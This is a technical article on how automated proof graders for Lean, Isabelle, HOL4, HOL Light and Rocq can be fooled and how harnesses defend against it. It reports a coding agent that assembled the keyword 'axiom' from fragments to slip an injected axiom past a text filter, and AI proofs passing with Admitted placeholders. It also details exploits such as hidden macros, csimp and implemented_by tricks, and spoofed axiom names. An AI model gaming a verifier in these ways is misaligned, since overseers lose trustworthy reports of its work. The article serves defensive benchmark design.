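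Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a no-axioms rule for benchmarks, under which a file may define a problem's statement as a proposition but never assert it. They also want harnesses to forbid axioms in imported modules, since every problem that imports such a module can use its axioms. In the worst case, which they call axiom injection, the environment contains an axiom that states the target theorem, and the solver only has to cite it.

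### Searching the source for the word "axiom"

*zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a test of AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures. The test banned 19 words from submissions, including `sorry` and `native_decide`, treated warnings as errors, and ran `#print axioms`. Of these measures, only `#print axioms` checks the finished proof for declared axioms.

Adomas Baliuka objected that Lean code can appear to prove a theorem without doing so, in ways that Hatfield's checks would miss. Baliuka did not know of any language model that had cheated on a benchmark like this, but expected that one eventually might. Hatfield agreed that the name "zero-trust" was not justified for the test and planned to add comparator.

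Word searches can reject harmless text and miss added axioms. A search for "axiom" rejects a comment about the axiom of choice, but misses an axiom declared in an imported file, `sorryAx` when `apply?` inserts it, and the axioms that native evaluation adds. More fundamentally, a Lean file can extend Lean's own syntax, so the text of a command may not show what Lean does with it.

*AXLE* (Jimmy Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Axiom Math's proof-checking service, illustrates this with a macro, a rule that rewrites one piece of syntax into another during elaboration. The example file defines a new command with a reassuring name, and the macro rewrites that command into an axiom that asserts `False`. A custom tactic, whose name resembles that of a standard one, then uses the axiom to prove 1 = 2. The keyword `axiom` appears in the macro's definition but not on the line that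 introduces the axiom, so a search for the bare word would find it, but a search for lines that begin with `axiom` would not.

A coding agent has added an axiom that even a search for the bare word `axiom` would not find. *FormalQualBench*, from the company Math Inc, is a benchmark of theorem statements at the level of PhD qualifying exams. According to Xin and colleagues, the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI) and OpenCode both submitted solutions that passed a plain build but reached the goal through a workaround in elaboration. One submission was for the Banach–Stone theorem, which concerns how far the continuous functions on a compact space determine the space. Its code joined two fragments of text to form the keyword, so the complete word appeared nowhere in the source, and then had Lean elaborate the resulting declaration. The injected axiom was then used to prove the theorem.

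Xin and colleagues attribute the assembled keyword to that one submission and do not identify the agent that wrote it. In its README for the benchmark, Math Inc does not mention the incident but tells users to check every proof with comparator, and the README's sample configuration permits only the three standard axioms. Splitting a keyword in two has no mathematical purpose, so this looks like an attempt to get around a text filter or an instruction against axioms, though that is a guess without the agent's instructions and a log of its work.

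A longer list of banned words would not solve the problem. Ordinary Lean projects use macros and join strings, and a program can construct a word in many other ways.

An audit of the finished environment avoids the problem because it does not depend on the source text. By the time the audit runs, Lean has expanded every macro and assembled every string, and the environment lists the new declaration as an axiom. AXLE's verification tool rejects both the macro example and the assembled keyword. For the macro example, its error message names the hidden axiom as outside the allowed set. The audit does depend on every declaration having reached the environment through the kernel. Code inside a submission can bypass the kernel, in which case there may be no axiom to find.

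### What a conditional theorem is worth

If the proof of a theorem P depends on an axiom A, replacing the axiom with a variable wherever the proof term uses it mechanically gives a proof of A → P ("if A, then P") that no longer depends on A as an axiom. An axiom with universe parameters may need a separate variable for each level at which the proof uses it. How useful the conditional is depends on A.

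Legendre's conjecture, for instance, is that a prime lies between any two consecutive squares. Suppose an author declares it as an axiom and uses it to bound the gap from a prime p to the next prime:

1. Let m² be the largest square below p. Then p lies between m² and (m + 1)².
2. By the axiom, there is a prime between (m + 1)² and (m + 2)².
3. The gap after p is therefore less than (m + 2)² − m² = 4m + 4, which is less than 4√p + 4.

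This implication holds whether or not Legendre's conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would establish the bound on gaps. The author could then replace the axiom with a theorem of the same name, and everything that depends on it would become unconditional without further changes. A single prime followed by a gap larger than the bound would disprove the conjecture.

If the axiom is false, the conditional gives no information about P. A false statement implies both P and not P, so a proof of an equation from `T10` is no reason to believe the equation. The conditional can also be uninformative when the axiom is true. If the axiom restates the theorem, as in axiom injection, the kernel has checked only "if P, then P".

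Lean defines "not A" as "if A, then `False`", so Wieser's one-line proof of `False` from `T10` is also a valid proof that `T10` is false. Anyone who doubts an axiom can try to derive `False` from it, and if they succeed, they have proved that the axiom is false.

A proof that relies on a false axiom can sometimes be repaired. Suppose a long proof assumes the rule n − 1 + 1 = n as an axiom, but uses it only for values of n that it has already shown to be positive. Lean can prove the rule once the condition 0 < n is added. The author then only has to supply the positivity facts wherever the proof uses the rule, and the theorem no longer needs the axiom. A mathematician who finds a false axiom may want to see how the proof uses it before abandoning the argument. A training harness that grades thousands of proofs can't check this for each one, so it has to reject the proof as submitted.

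## Oracles in Isabelle and unproved theorems in other provers

Lean keeps the proof term of every theorem, so anyone can later list the axioms a proof uses or, as de Moura notes in *The State of Lean* (2026), export the proof for independent checking. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow an older design that normally discards the proof and keeps only the theorem. In these systems, an assumption has to be recorded when it is introduced, because there may be no proof to search afterwards.

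### Theorems as a protected type

The older design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s. Its users programmed it in ML, a language where every value has a type, and a theorem was a value of type `thm`. Only the kernel's functions could produce such a value. One of them took the theorems "A implies B" and A and returned the theorem B. A tactic could call these functions in any order, but the ML compiler rejected any program that constructed a `thm` another way.

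In slides on the design's history, Isabelle's creator, Paulson, quotes the 1979 preface to the LCF book. According to the preface, this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs", which tended to fill up the computer's memory.

An LCF-style kernel checks each proof step as it happens, while Lean's kernel checks a complete term after elaboration. Both designs protect against faulty tactics, but someone who receives an LCF-style theorem without its proof can recheck it only by running the whole proof script again. Isabelle's kernel can record proof terms as it goes, but the Isabelle implementation manual describes this as an option that the user switches on.

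The manual also lists the kernel's primitive rules, one of which makes every axiom of the current theory a theorem. An Isabelle theory is a collection of types, constants and axioms, and it serves the same purpose as Lean's environment.

### How an oracle makes a theorem

An oracle is outside code that Isabelle allows to produce theorems without deriving them. Isabelle's *Documentation of oracles and their syntax* (1996) introduces it as a link to a trusted external reasoner. Such a program may settle in a second what the kernel's functions would take far longer to derive. Lean's native evaluation similarly gains speed by trusting a compiled program's answer.

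Urban (2019), in *Writing an Oracle*, gives a small example for users who want a fast solver and "do not care whether it is sound". The solver decides formulas made only of true-or-false variables and equivalences, such as p = (q = p) = q. The process has five steps:

1. The author registers the oracle by giving `Thm.add_oracle` a name, here `iff_oracle`, and an ML function. The function must return a certified proposition, which is a statement that the kernel has type-checked. `Thm.add_oracle` hands back a function that takes the same input but returns a `thm`.
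2. A proof calls the new function on its goal. Urban's code translates the goal into text and sends it to the solver. If the solver answers "true", the code returns the goal unchanged, and otherwise it raises an error.
3. The kernel turns the returned proposition into a theorem and attaches a tag with the oracle's name. It doesn't check whether the proposition is true.
4. Later proofs use the theorem like any other, and the kernel passes the tag on to everything they derive from it.
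5. A reader runs the command `thm_oracles` on a theorem to see which oracles it depends on.

A formula of this kind is always true exactly when each variable occurs an even number of times. If a bug made the solver also accept p = q, Isabelle would have a theorem that any two propositions are equivalent. Substituting "true" for p and "false" for q gives a proof of `False`, and the kernel would carry out that substitution correctly. `thm_oracles` would list `iff_oracle` for the result, no matter how many steps later it was derived.

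The Isabelle manual (2019 revision) describes an oracle as a function that "produces axioms on the fly". Logically, each call is an instance of the axiom rule, but in practice it differs from a declared axiom because it is tagged. A registered oracle can also assert any number of propositions, whereas a declared axiom states only one.

### What the tags record

Makarius Wenzel, who manages Isabelle's releases, added the `thm_oracles` command in August 2019. According to the text accompanying the change (Wenzel 2019, *added command 'thm_oracles'*), it covers "the full graph of transitive dependencies", so it finds oracles that a theorem depends on only indirectly, through other lemmas. The manual had previously directed readers to a theorem's status, which the kernel source file *Pure/thm.ML* defines as three yes-or-no flags: "oracle", "unfinished" and "failed". The "oracle" flag shows that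 some oracle was involved but not which one. This matters because an unfinished proof calls for a different response than a trusted arithmetic solver does.

Programs can call the matching ML function, `Thm_Deps.all_oracles`, which returns the name of each oracle and, if Isabelle was recording enough detail at the time, the proposition that the oracle asserted. From the proposition, a reader can tell whether an author skipped the proof of a routine inequality or of the main theorem.

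Such a record can miss some uses of an oracle. In 2017 Isabelle users were circulating a way to lose the tag through type classes, which are named sets of operations and assumptions that a type can satisfy. The example "proved" 1 + 1 = 3 with `sorry`, defined a class that assumes 1 + 1 = 3, and used the false lemma to show that the natural numbers belong to the class. The class then supplied 1 + 1 = 3 as a fact about natural numbers, and a search for oracles behind that fact found none. By August 2019 the manual stated that the kernel's record includes this implicit reasoning about type classes. A harness built on an Isabelle version from before the change would need another defence.

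### Sorry and the skip_proof oracle

Isabelle's `sorry` is an oracle called `skip_proof`. Makarius's source code in *Pure/skip_proof.ML* registers it with `Thm.add_oracle`, like any other oracle, and supplies the identity function, `I`. `skip_proof` therefore returns whatever proposition it receives, whereas Urban's oracle calls a solver first.

If the goal has local assumptions, the tactic `cheat_tac` first builds the statement "these assumptions imply the goal" and obtains it from the oracle. It then uses the assumptions to derive the goal itself. The resulting theorem and its consequences all carry the `skip_proof` tag, which Isabelle users can look for to find unproved gaps, as Lean users can with `sorryAx`.

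Isabelle users can use `sorry` freely in an interactive session, but `isabelle build`, the command that checks whole projects, should reject it unless they turn on the option `quick_and_dirty`, which is off by default.

That safeguard failed in Isabelle2025-1, which came out on 17 December 2025 according to *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2025). Makarius (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that a different option, which controls the display of results and is on by default, made the build treat every command as interactive and therefore accept `sorry`. The developers replaced the release in January 2026, the first time since 2013 that they had needed to do so.

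For about a month, a harness that ran the newest Isabelle and treated a successful build as proof would have rewarded `sorry` on every problem. The kernel had no bug, and `thm_oracles` could still report the oracle tags. DeepSeek's harness had a similar weakness because it also relied on a convenience feature, meant for human authors, to reveal missing proofs.

Interactive output is even less reliable. Weisberger and Fleury (2022) discuss an attempted induction proof that every number n equals n + 1. The case for zero fails, and Isabelle marks the error there. But it still prints the statement as a theorem at the end of the proof, and so does the command for displaying theorems. Fleury explains that Isabelle is "optimistic" because it could not otherwise work on several parts of a file in parallel.

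### Tags on proofs without a sorry

Turning on `quick_and_dirty` also lets Isabelle use `skip_proof` in place of some proofs that it would normally carry out internally. For instance, when an author defines a datatype or a recursive function, Isabelle has to prove a number of basic facts about it, and skipping those proofs saves time.

One user defined a function that returns 0 for every input and proved, with a one-word automatic proof, that it gives the same answer for 5 and 7. The theorem had no `skip_proof` tag in an interactive session, but it had one in a build with `quick_and_dirty` on. The file contained no `sorry`. The tag appeared because Isabelle had skipped part of the work of defining the function.

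Benchmark files often contain `sorry` in place of proofs, so an operator may switch on `quick_and_dirty` to get them to build. An oracle check in the same build could then lead a grader to reject honest solutions. The tag is accurate, since the theorem does depend on a skipped proof, but it was the operator, not the solver, who left that proof out. The simplest remedy is to run the final check on the completed file with the option off.

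### Oracles and declared axioms

Isabelle authors can also declare an axiom outright, with the command `axiomatization`. The reference manual from Isabelle marks both this command and `oracle` with the warning "(axiomatic!)". The two leave different traces, though:

```isabelle
axiomatization where cheat: False
lemma a: "(1::nat) = 2" using cheat by simp
lemma b: "(1::nat) = 2" sorry
thm_oracles a
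thm_oracles b
```

The last command lists `skip_proof` for `b`. `thm_oracles` lists nothing for `a`, because its proof uses no oracle. The `quick_and_dirty` build option doesn't help either, because it doesn't affect declared axioms. A harness that runs only `thm_oracles` will therefore pass a file that assumes `False`.

To find `cheat`, the harness has to inspect the theory's axioms, which the kernel's ML function `Thm.axioms_of` lists. Unlike Lean's `#print axioms`, this function doesn't show which axioms a particular theorem needs. If Isabelle has recorded proof terms, a program can search them for the axioms that a proof cites.

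A permitted-axiom list also takes more work in Isabelle. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021) treats the definitions of constants and types as axioms, so a theory's axioms include many harmless equations along with any real assumptions. A list that allowed only a few fixed names would reject every file that defines something new. The operator needs either a way to separate definitions from assumptions or a rule against `axiomatization` that a submission can't get around.

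### Re-checking an Isabelle proof term

Nipkow and Roßkopf wrote a re-checker for Isabelle's proof terms and proved it correct, using Isabelle itself. The proof relates the checker to a formal description of Isabelle's logic that takes about 300 lines. The part of Isabelle's own kernel that defines the type of theorems takes about 2,500. Judgements in the description have the form

Θ, Γ ⊢ A

which reads "A is provable from the theory Θ and the hypotheses Γ". Θ consists of a signature, which lists the available types and constants, and a set of axioms. The correctness theorem guarantees that if the checker accepts a proof of A in the theory Θ, then A is provable from Θ and the hypotheses that the proof lists. As with Lean's kernel, the guarantee is relative to what is in Θ.

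Before checking a proof, the checker confirms that each axiom in the theory is a well-typed proposition and that the basic axioms about equality are present. `cheat` meets these conditions, so the checker accepts any proof that uses it, just as Lean's re-checkers do.

The checker's proof format has eight kinds of step, such as citing an axiom or applying an implication, but none for calling an oracle. The 150 lines of code that connect the checker to Isabelle reject any proof that contains an oracle call. So `a` in the example above would pass this checker and `b` would fail, although both assume something false. Rejection is the cautious choice, but a different checker could treat the oracle's proposition as an axiom and report it. Better still, the external tool could supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning detailed enough for the kernel to replay, so that the proof wouldn't need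 an oracle.

Keeping `sorry` out also depends on the order of checking. Isabelle calls the checker after proving each new named theorem, and once the theorem passes, the connecting code adds it to the axioms for later checks. When a later proof cites an earlier lemma, the checker therefore treats the lemma as an axiom and can't tell from that proof alone whether the lemma had a real proof or a `sorry`. The lemma's own earlier check keeps `sorry` out. An operator who checked only the final theorem and supplied its lemmas as unchecked axioms would lose this protection.

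This checker isn't ready for everyday grading. Nipkow and Roßkopf checked all 55,000 lines of the set theory that comes with Isabelle in 25 minutes. For HOL, the logic that most Isabelle users work in, they checked about 10,000 lines, about 12% of its Main library, in 26 minutes. They attribute the slowness to inefficient data structures and repeated checks on types, neither of which is a limitation in principle. Users also have to trust the connecting code and the part of Isabelle that turns a file's text into internal terms.

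### The circular proof of 2016

Re-checking proof terms does remove errors in the reasoning itself. Isabelle had an example in December 2016, when Peter Lammich reported a file in which a theorem was used to prove itself. *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy* (Makarius, 2016) quotes the report, which covers every version from 2015 to the latest release candidate at the time, and adds that the 2013 and 2014 versions behaved the same way. The normal batch build accepted the file too.

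The cause lay in how Isabelle runs tasks in parallel. To avoid waiting for a long proof, Isabelle can issue a theorem as a promise, with the statement fixed and the proof still to come. Other proofs can use the promised theorem in the meantime. This is safe as long as Isabelle tracks which promises each proof relies on and ensures that no promise relies on itself.

Lammich and Ondřej Kunčar reduced the file to a small proof of `False`. Kunčar (2016) reported in the same discussion that Isabelle detected the cycle if they removed one call to the function that attaches a name to a finished derivation. That function appeared to drop the list of outstanding promises. Makarius confirmed that the handling of promises conflicted with the handling of proof terms. On 16 December, he fixed the problem by restoring a step that an earlier change had removed. With that step in place, the check never finishes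 on a circular proof, which reveals the circularity.

An audit of oracles and axioms would not have caught the circular proof, because it needed no oracle and no extra axiom. In a mailing-list exchange with Makarius, Pollack and Paulson, Tobias Nipkow reported that the existing proof-term checker failed on the proof, as it should. He noted that this checker shared much of its code with the rest of Isabelle, so even a re-checker with limited independence was enough to catch this proof.

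A proof term must state where each step comes from. If a checker works through theorems in order, it cannot look up the theorem that a circular proof cites, because that theorem has not been established yet. Nipkow and Roßkopf mention the 2016 bug as a reason for checking proof terms instead of trying to verify Isabelle's multithreaded code. In their system, the connecting code enforces the order, and the verified program did not yet include an explicit check for cycles.

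The bug and the axiom `cheat` both yield a proof of `False`, but the proof from `cheat` passes every correct re-checker. In a discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues, Lawrence Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His judgement concerned people doing their own research, not a policy rewarded for each accepted proof.

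### HOL4, HOL Light and Rocq

HOL4 has almost the same mechanism as Isabelle. Its function `mk_oracle_thm` takes a tag and a statement and returns the statement as a theorem. The manual page, HOL's *mk_oracle_thm*, demonstrates this with the tag `SimonSays` and the statement that every proposition is true. One ordinary step then gives `F`, HOL4's name for falsehood, and with tags visible the system prints the result as

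```
[oracles: SimonSays] [axioms: ] [] |- F
```

Tags accumulate, and no function removes them. If a proof combines this theorem with one from a second oracle called `Serena`, the result lists both names. HOL4 prints oracles and axioms side by side, so a reader is less likely than in Isabelle to check one and forget the other.

HOL Light has a smaller kernel and keeps less information. An author can assert a statement with `new_axiom` or close a goal with the placeholder tactic `CHEAT_TAC`. Either one adds an entry to a session-wide list, which `axioms ()` returns. The list doesn't show which theorems depend on which entry.

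Rocq, like Lean, stores proof terms. Ending an incomplete proof with `Admitted` turns the theorem into an axiom. `Print Assumptions` searches a theorem's dependencies for axioms, much as `#print axioms` does. A separate program, `coqchk`, rechecks compiled files. It accepts an admitted theorem as an axiom and can print the axioms it relied on.

| Device | Trace left | Command that shows it | Treatment by a separate checker |
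| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isabelle: `oracle`, including `sorry` | A tag on the theorem and everything derived from it | `thm_oracles` | The checker by Nipkow and Roßkopf rejects it |
| Isabelle: `axiomatization` | An axiom in the theory | `Thm.axioms_of`, an ML function | The same checker accepts it |
| HOL4: `mk_oracle_thm` | A tag on the theorem and everything derived from it | `Thm.tag`, or printing with `show_tags` on | With no derivation to check, it must reject the theorem or assume it |
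| HOL Light: `new_axiom`, `CHEAT_TAC` | An entry in the session's list of axioms | `axioms ()` | It must reject the statement or assume it |
| Rocq: `Admitted` | An axiom with the theorem's name | `Print Assumptions` | `coqchk` accepts it and can list it |

A thread on the Rocq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, recommends that automatic builds fail if a file contains `Admitted`, if it uses an axiom that isn't on an approved list, or if `Print Assumptions` returns anything for a public theorem. The last rule makes the approved list pointless for public theorems, because a theorem that uses an approved axiom still fails. A project that relies on classical logic therefore has to choose between the two rules. The thread also mentions AI-generated proofs that use placeholders like `Admitted` and pass unless somebody filters them out.

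### A HOL Light benchmark for language models

Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to deal with all this in *s2n-bignum-bench*, which uses HOL Light, a system that does not tag its theorems. The benchmark contains 2,284 theorems that experts proved in HOL Light while verifying s2n-bignum, a library of cryptographic assembly routines that Amazon Web Services uses. Some are general facts about machine words, and 859 state that a whole routine computes the right result. A model receives the statement of a theorem and has to write a proof.

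Each problem comes with a setup file that recreates the definitions and earlier theorems the original authors had available. The benchmark replaces each proof in this file with `CHEAT_TAC` so that a solver can cite the earlier theorems without seeing how they were proved. As a result, the session contains many unproved assumptions before the solver starts, and the harness can't simply insist on HOL Light's standard axioms.

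The harness compares the output of `axioms ()` before and after the submitted proof runs, and returns the verdict "CHEATING" if the two differ. This catches both `new_axiom` and `CHEAT_TAC`, however the submission spells them. The paper's main text requires the two lists to be identical, while its appendix describes comparing their lengths. The two checks are equivalent as long as entries can only be added.

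An "OK" verdict therefore means only that the theorem follows from the earlier ones in the library. This is a reasonable test because the library's own build checks the original proofs. The verdict would be weaker if someone reused the setup files with earlier theorems that had never been proved.

The axiom comparison is reliable only if the submission doesn't alter the harness's code. HOL Light proofs are programs in OCaml, a dialect of ML, and the harness pastes each answer into a larger program. An answer could close the surrounding expression early and then add its own commands, such as a new definition of `axioms`. Rao and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. They first run an OCaml parser on each answer and reject it unless it is exactly one valid expression. This prevents an answer from adding further top-level commands,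 although a single OCaml expression can still run code.

As a first test, they gave each problem once to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI has since superseded, and told it not to use `CHEAT_TAC` or `new_axiom`. On its higher effort setting, the model proved 121 theorems (5.3%), but none of the 859 about whole routines. Only 766 of its answers passed the syntax check, of which 121 succeeded, 594 failed, and 51 ran out of time or hit an error. On the lower setting, 743 answers passed the check and 101 succeeded, and the rest also failed, ran out of time or hit an error. So none of the 1,509 answers that ran received the verdict "CHEATING".

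That is weak evidence about what a policy would do in training, because the model had only one attempt at each problem, was explicitly told not to cheat, and had nothing to gain from a false success.

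## Proofs that rest on compiled or replaced code

Lean's closest counterpart to an Isabelle oracle is native evaluation, in which Lean runs a compiled program as part of a proof and accepts its answer as true. Proofs usually invoke it with the `native_decide` tactic, which AI provers use regularly, mostly for harmless arithmetic. Native evaluation is a problem for graders because the compiled form of a function can differ from the definition the kernel uses.

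### How `native_decide` works

A proposition is decidable in Lean if someone has supplied a procedure that returns either a proof of it or a proof of its negation. Equality of two natural numbers is decidable, for example. For a decidable proposition p, the expression `decide p` is the procedure's answer as a Boolean, and a library theorem derives p from `decide p = true`.

The ordinary `decide` tactic works out that answer by unfolding definitions, which is reliable but slow. `native_decide` uses compiled code instead. In current versions of Lean, a proof that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2 goes as follows:

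1. Elaboration forms the expression `decide (Nat.gcd 90 92 = 2)`, which contains no variables and therefore has a definite value.
2. Lean compiles this expression and runs it. If the answer is `false`, the tactic fails.
3. If the answer is `true`, the tactic adds an axiom that the expression equals `true`, as Lean's documentation of the underlying function describes.
4. The library theorem turns this axiom into a proof of the original statement.

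The kernel checks step 4 and confirms that the axiom in step 3 is well formed. It never computes the divisor.

### Attributes that replace a definition

Definitions that are convenient for proofs often make slow programs. Lean therefore has three attributes, or labels on declarations, that make the compiler use different code from the definition:

- `extern` links a function to code outside Lean, usually in C. Lean's arithmetic on large numbers works this way.
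- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function. The author doesn't have to prove that the two functions agree.
- `csimp` goes on a theorem that two functions are equal, and tells the compiler to replace the first with the second. It affects only code that Lean compiles after the theorem, according to Lean's documentation.

The kernel ignores all three and works from the original definition. A toy function shows what happens when the replacement is wrong:

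```lean
def plusTwo (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 2
@[implemented_by plusTwo]
def plusOne (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1
theorem fromKernel : plusOne 0 = 1 := rfl
theorem fromCompiler : plusOne 0 = 2 := by native_decide
theorem clash : 1 = 2 := fromKernel.symm.trans fromCompiler
```

For `fromKernel`, the kernel unfolds `plusOne 0` to 0 + 1 and gets 1. For `fromCompiler`, the compiled program calls `plusTwo`, gets 2 and reports that the equation holds. `clash` combines the two results into a proof of 1 = 2.

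An axiom audit shows whether a proof used native evaluation, but it doesn't list replacement attributes such as `implemented_by`. An audit of `fromKernel` correctly reports no axioms, because the false replacement on `plusOne` had no effect on the proof. An audit of `clash` shows that the proof used native evaluation, but it doesn't mention `implemented_by` or `plusTwo`.

This is enough for a grader who cares only about theorems and forbids native evaluation, but not if the policy also has to write a program that people will run, because a correct proof about `plusOne` doesn't describe the code that runs in its place. SafeVerify's documentation on Reservoir warns that the tool doesn't check for `implemented_by` or `extern`, which are hard to find in compiled files, and suggests banning them in the source code when they matter.

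### False results without an attribute

A proof can also exploit a mismatch already in Lean. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked for ways to do this without new axioms or `implemented_by` declarations. Robin Arnez answered with a function that reads Lean's running count of the work it has done.

In its simplest form, the function ignores its input, so by definition it returns the same value for 0 and 1, and an ordinary tactic can prove this. In compiled code, the two calls read the counter at different moments and get different values, so `native_decide` proves that they are unequal, and the two results together give `False`. Rute pointed out that the whole argument fits into a single tactic proof. A search for suspicious attributes or declarations would find nothing in it.

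Variants still worked on a development version of Lean at the end of July 2025. Cameron Zwarich, a Lean developer, was working on a fix and wanted a plan for the remaining bugs in `native_decide`, starting with those that reinforcement learning on Lean's mathematical library was likely to run into. Rute thought faulty `implemented_by` declarations in libraries were the most likely problem in practice, but said developers fix these as soon as they find them.

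### The axioms before Lean 4.29

Up to Lean version 4.28, every use of native evaluation relied on one general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. In simplified form, the axiom is that if `reduceBool a` equals `b`, then `a` equals `b`. In the logic, `reduceBool` is an ordinary function on Booleans, but the official kernel had a special rule that evaluated `reduceBool a` by running the compiled code for `a` and using the result.

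The audit also listed `Lean.trustCompiler`, an axiom that asserts only `True` and therefore adds nothing to the logic. Lean's developers introduced it to mark proofs that rely on compiled code. According to Lean's release notes, the audit could omit this marker for a time because the search for axioms didn't look inside the statements of other axioms. A harness that searched the audit only for `Lean.trustCompiler` could have missed a proof that relied on compiled code, but one with a list of permitted axioms would still have stopped at `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

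Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that accepting this axiom means trusting much more than the compiler. Any file can add replacements with the three attributes, so accepting the axiom means accepting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Carneiro thought the only useful check on `ofReduceBool` was that it was absent.

Henrik Böving defended one use of compiled code in proofs, the tactic `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width machine words. The tactic turns the statement into a logic problem, has an outside solver produce a certificate, and checks the certificate with compiled Lean code, so nobody has to trust the solver. Böving argued that the set of replacements this code uses is bounded because they all come from Lean's core library, where people can review them.

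Carneiro answered that nobody could tell afterwards whether an `ofReduceBool` in an audit had come from `bv_decide`, and gave an example:

1. A definition `lie` has the value `false`. A `csimp` lemma claims that it equals `true`, and the lemma's proof cites the lemma itself, which Lean allows because the author has marked it `unsafe`.
2. A second definition, `prog`, is equal to `lie`. Lean compiles it with the replacement, so it returns `true`. `ofReduceBool` turns that answer into a theorem, which contradicts the definition and gives `False`.
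3. The `csimp` label is local and disappears at the end of its section. A macro then makes the text `bv_decide` insert the proof of `False`.

The last theorem in the file states `False`, and its visible proof is `by bv_decide`. The audit lists only `ofReduceBool`, as it did at the time for a legitimate native computation. A search for `csimp` labels on the two definitions finds none. Of the checks that Carneiro ran, only a printout of the compiled code for `prog` revealed the trick.

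### One axiom for each computation

In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a new design that replaced the general axiom with the procedure described at the start of this section. The tactic, rather than the kernel, now runs the program. The change arrived in version 4.29 in March 2026, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference (2026). Version 4.35 removed the old machinery altogether, according to Lean's manual.

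In Breitner's example, an audit that used to list `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` now lists `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. The name identifies the theorem and the tactic, and an author can click it to go to the line that added the axiom. A proof with many computations has many such axioms. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports 1,215 of them for its main theorem, along with the three standard axioms.

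The new axioms are easier to examine because each one states a particular result. The axiom for `fromCompiler` above asserts that `decide (plusOne 0 = 2)` equals `true`. A reader can have the kernel evaluate the same expression, which gives `false` and refutes the axiom. The old audit contained nothing so specific to test. However, compiled code was used for its speed, and the kernel may be too slow to check a long computation this way.

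The new names also make a permitted-axiom list harder to write. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation for AXLE's verification tool, explains how operators can allow native evaluation. For Lean 4.28 and earlier, they add the fixed names `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat`. From 4.29 on, the names depend on the theorem, so operators have to use a pattern such as `main._native.native_decide.*`, where the asterisk matches anything.

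A pattern matches the name and ignores the statement. If the task is to prove a theorem called `main`, a submission could declare

```lean
axiom main._native.native_decide.ax_1 : False
```

and use it to prove `main`. No computation has taken place, but the axiom's name matches the pattern. Axiom Math therefore recommends against patterns for code from untrusted authors, which includes any policy in training.

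The old fixed names did not have this weakness, because they already belonged to declarations in Lean's core library and a kernel rejects a second declaration with the same name. But permitting those names allowed any false result that compiled code could produce, including `clash`.

Checking the form of each axiom would help only a little. A harness could accept only axioms of the form "this expression equals `true`", which would exclude `False`, but a submission could still declare an axiom that `decide (1 = 2)` equals `true`. To exclude that, the harness would have to repeat the computation without any replacements from the submission. Axiom Math has a separate option, off by default, for the axioms that `bv_decide` generates.

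### The report about `csimp` lemmas

`csimp` looks like the safest of the three attributes because it requires a proof that the two functions are equal. But that proof can rest on an axiom, and in March 2025 Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, showed that the audit did not mention it. The file below uses the same trick with the axiom `cheat`:

```lean
axiom cheat : False
def three : Nat := 3
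def four : Nat := 4
@[csimp] theorem swap : three = four := cheat.elim
theorem wrong : three = 4 := by native_decide
```

Wieser's audit of the final theorem listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the false axiom. The proof term for `wrong` doesn't refer to `swap`, because only the compiler uses that lemma. An audit follows references in proof terms, so it never reached the axiom.

Kim Morrison suggested that Lean could refuse `csimp` lemmas that depend on nonstandard axioms. Wieser preferred a warning that such a lemma is no safer than `implemented_by`, since authors might reasonably leave a `sorry` in one while they work. Morrison agreed, but wanted to exempt `sorryAx` from the warning. Wieser replied that an author could then hide a `sorry` behind a `csimp` lemma and claim that the theorem has no gaps. Morrison was assuming that a `sorry` never reaches a project's main branch, and accepted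 the objection for projects where one might.

Wieser filed the problem as an issue, and Bhavik Mehta still cited it in Rute's thread two months later. It is unclear whether Lean ever added the warning. As documented, the new design doesn't trace `cheat` either, but would list an axiom that amounts to `three = 4`, which the kernel can refute. A strict permitted-axiom list rejects `wrong` under both designs because it permits neither `ofReduceBool` nor the generated axiom.

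### Why a re-checker cannot confirm the answer

Lean's manual for version 4.29 explains that re-checkers can't check these proofs because they lack access to the Lean compiler. Under the old design, trying to check one usually caused an error, because replay loads declarations without their compiled code and the kernel found none to run when it reached `reduceBool`. A sample report in Reservoir's *LeanParanoia*, the documentation for another proof-checking tool, shows this error as an "unknown declaration" whose name contains `_nativeDecide`. Legitimate proofs also produce this message, although it looks like a sign of a damaged file.

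Under the new design, a re-checker doesn't need to run any code. It finds an axiom and, as with `cheat`, accepts it if the operator has permitted its name. Replay can therefore finish, and the re-checker can confirm everything in the proof except the computed answer.

The re-checker would benefit from a second fast evaluator that follows the kernel's definitions and ignores a submission's replacements. A copy of Lean's compiler would add little, because it would either apply the same replacements and reproduce `plusOne 0 = 2`, or unfold the kernel's definitions and be as slow as the kernel.

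### SafeVerify on coding agents' proofs

In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (December 2025) reported how many proofs by coding agents passed SafeVerify, which accepts only the standard axioms. The problems came from several benchmarks, including miniF2F and PutnamBench. All the proofs counted had compiled without a `sorry`.

| Model | Proofs that compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Share |
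| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 87% |

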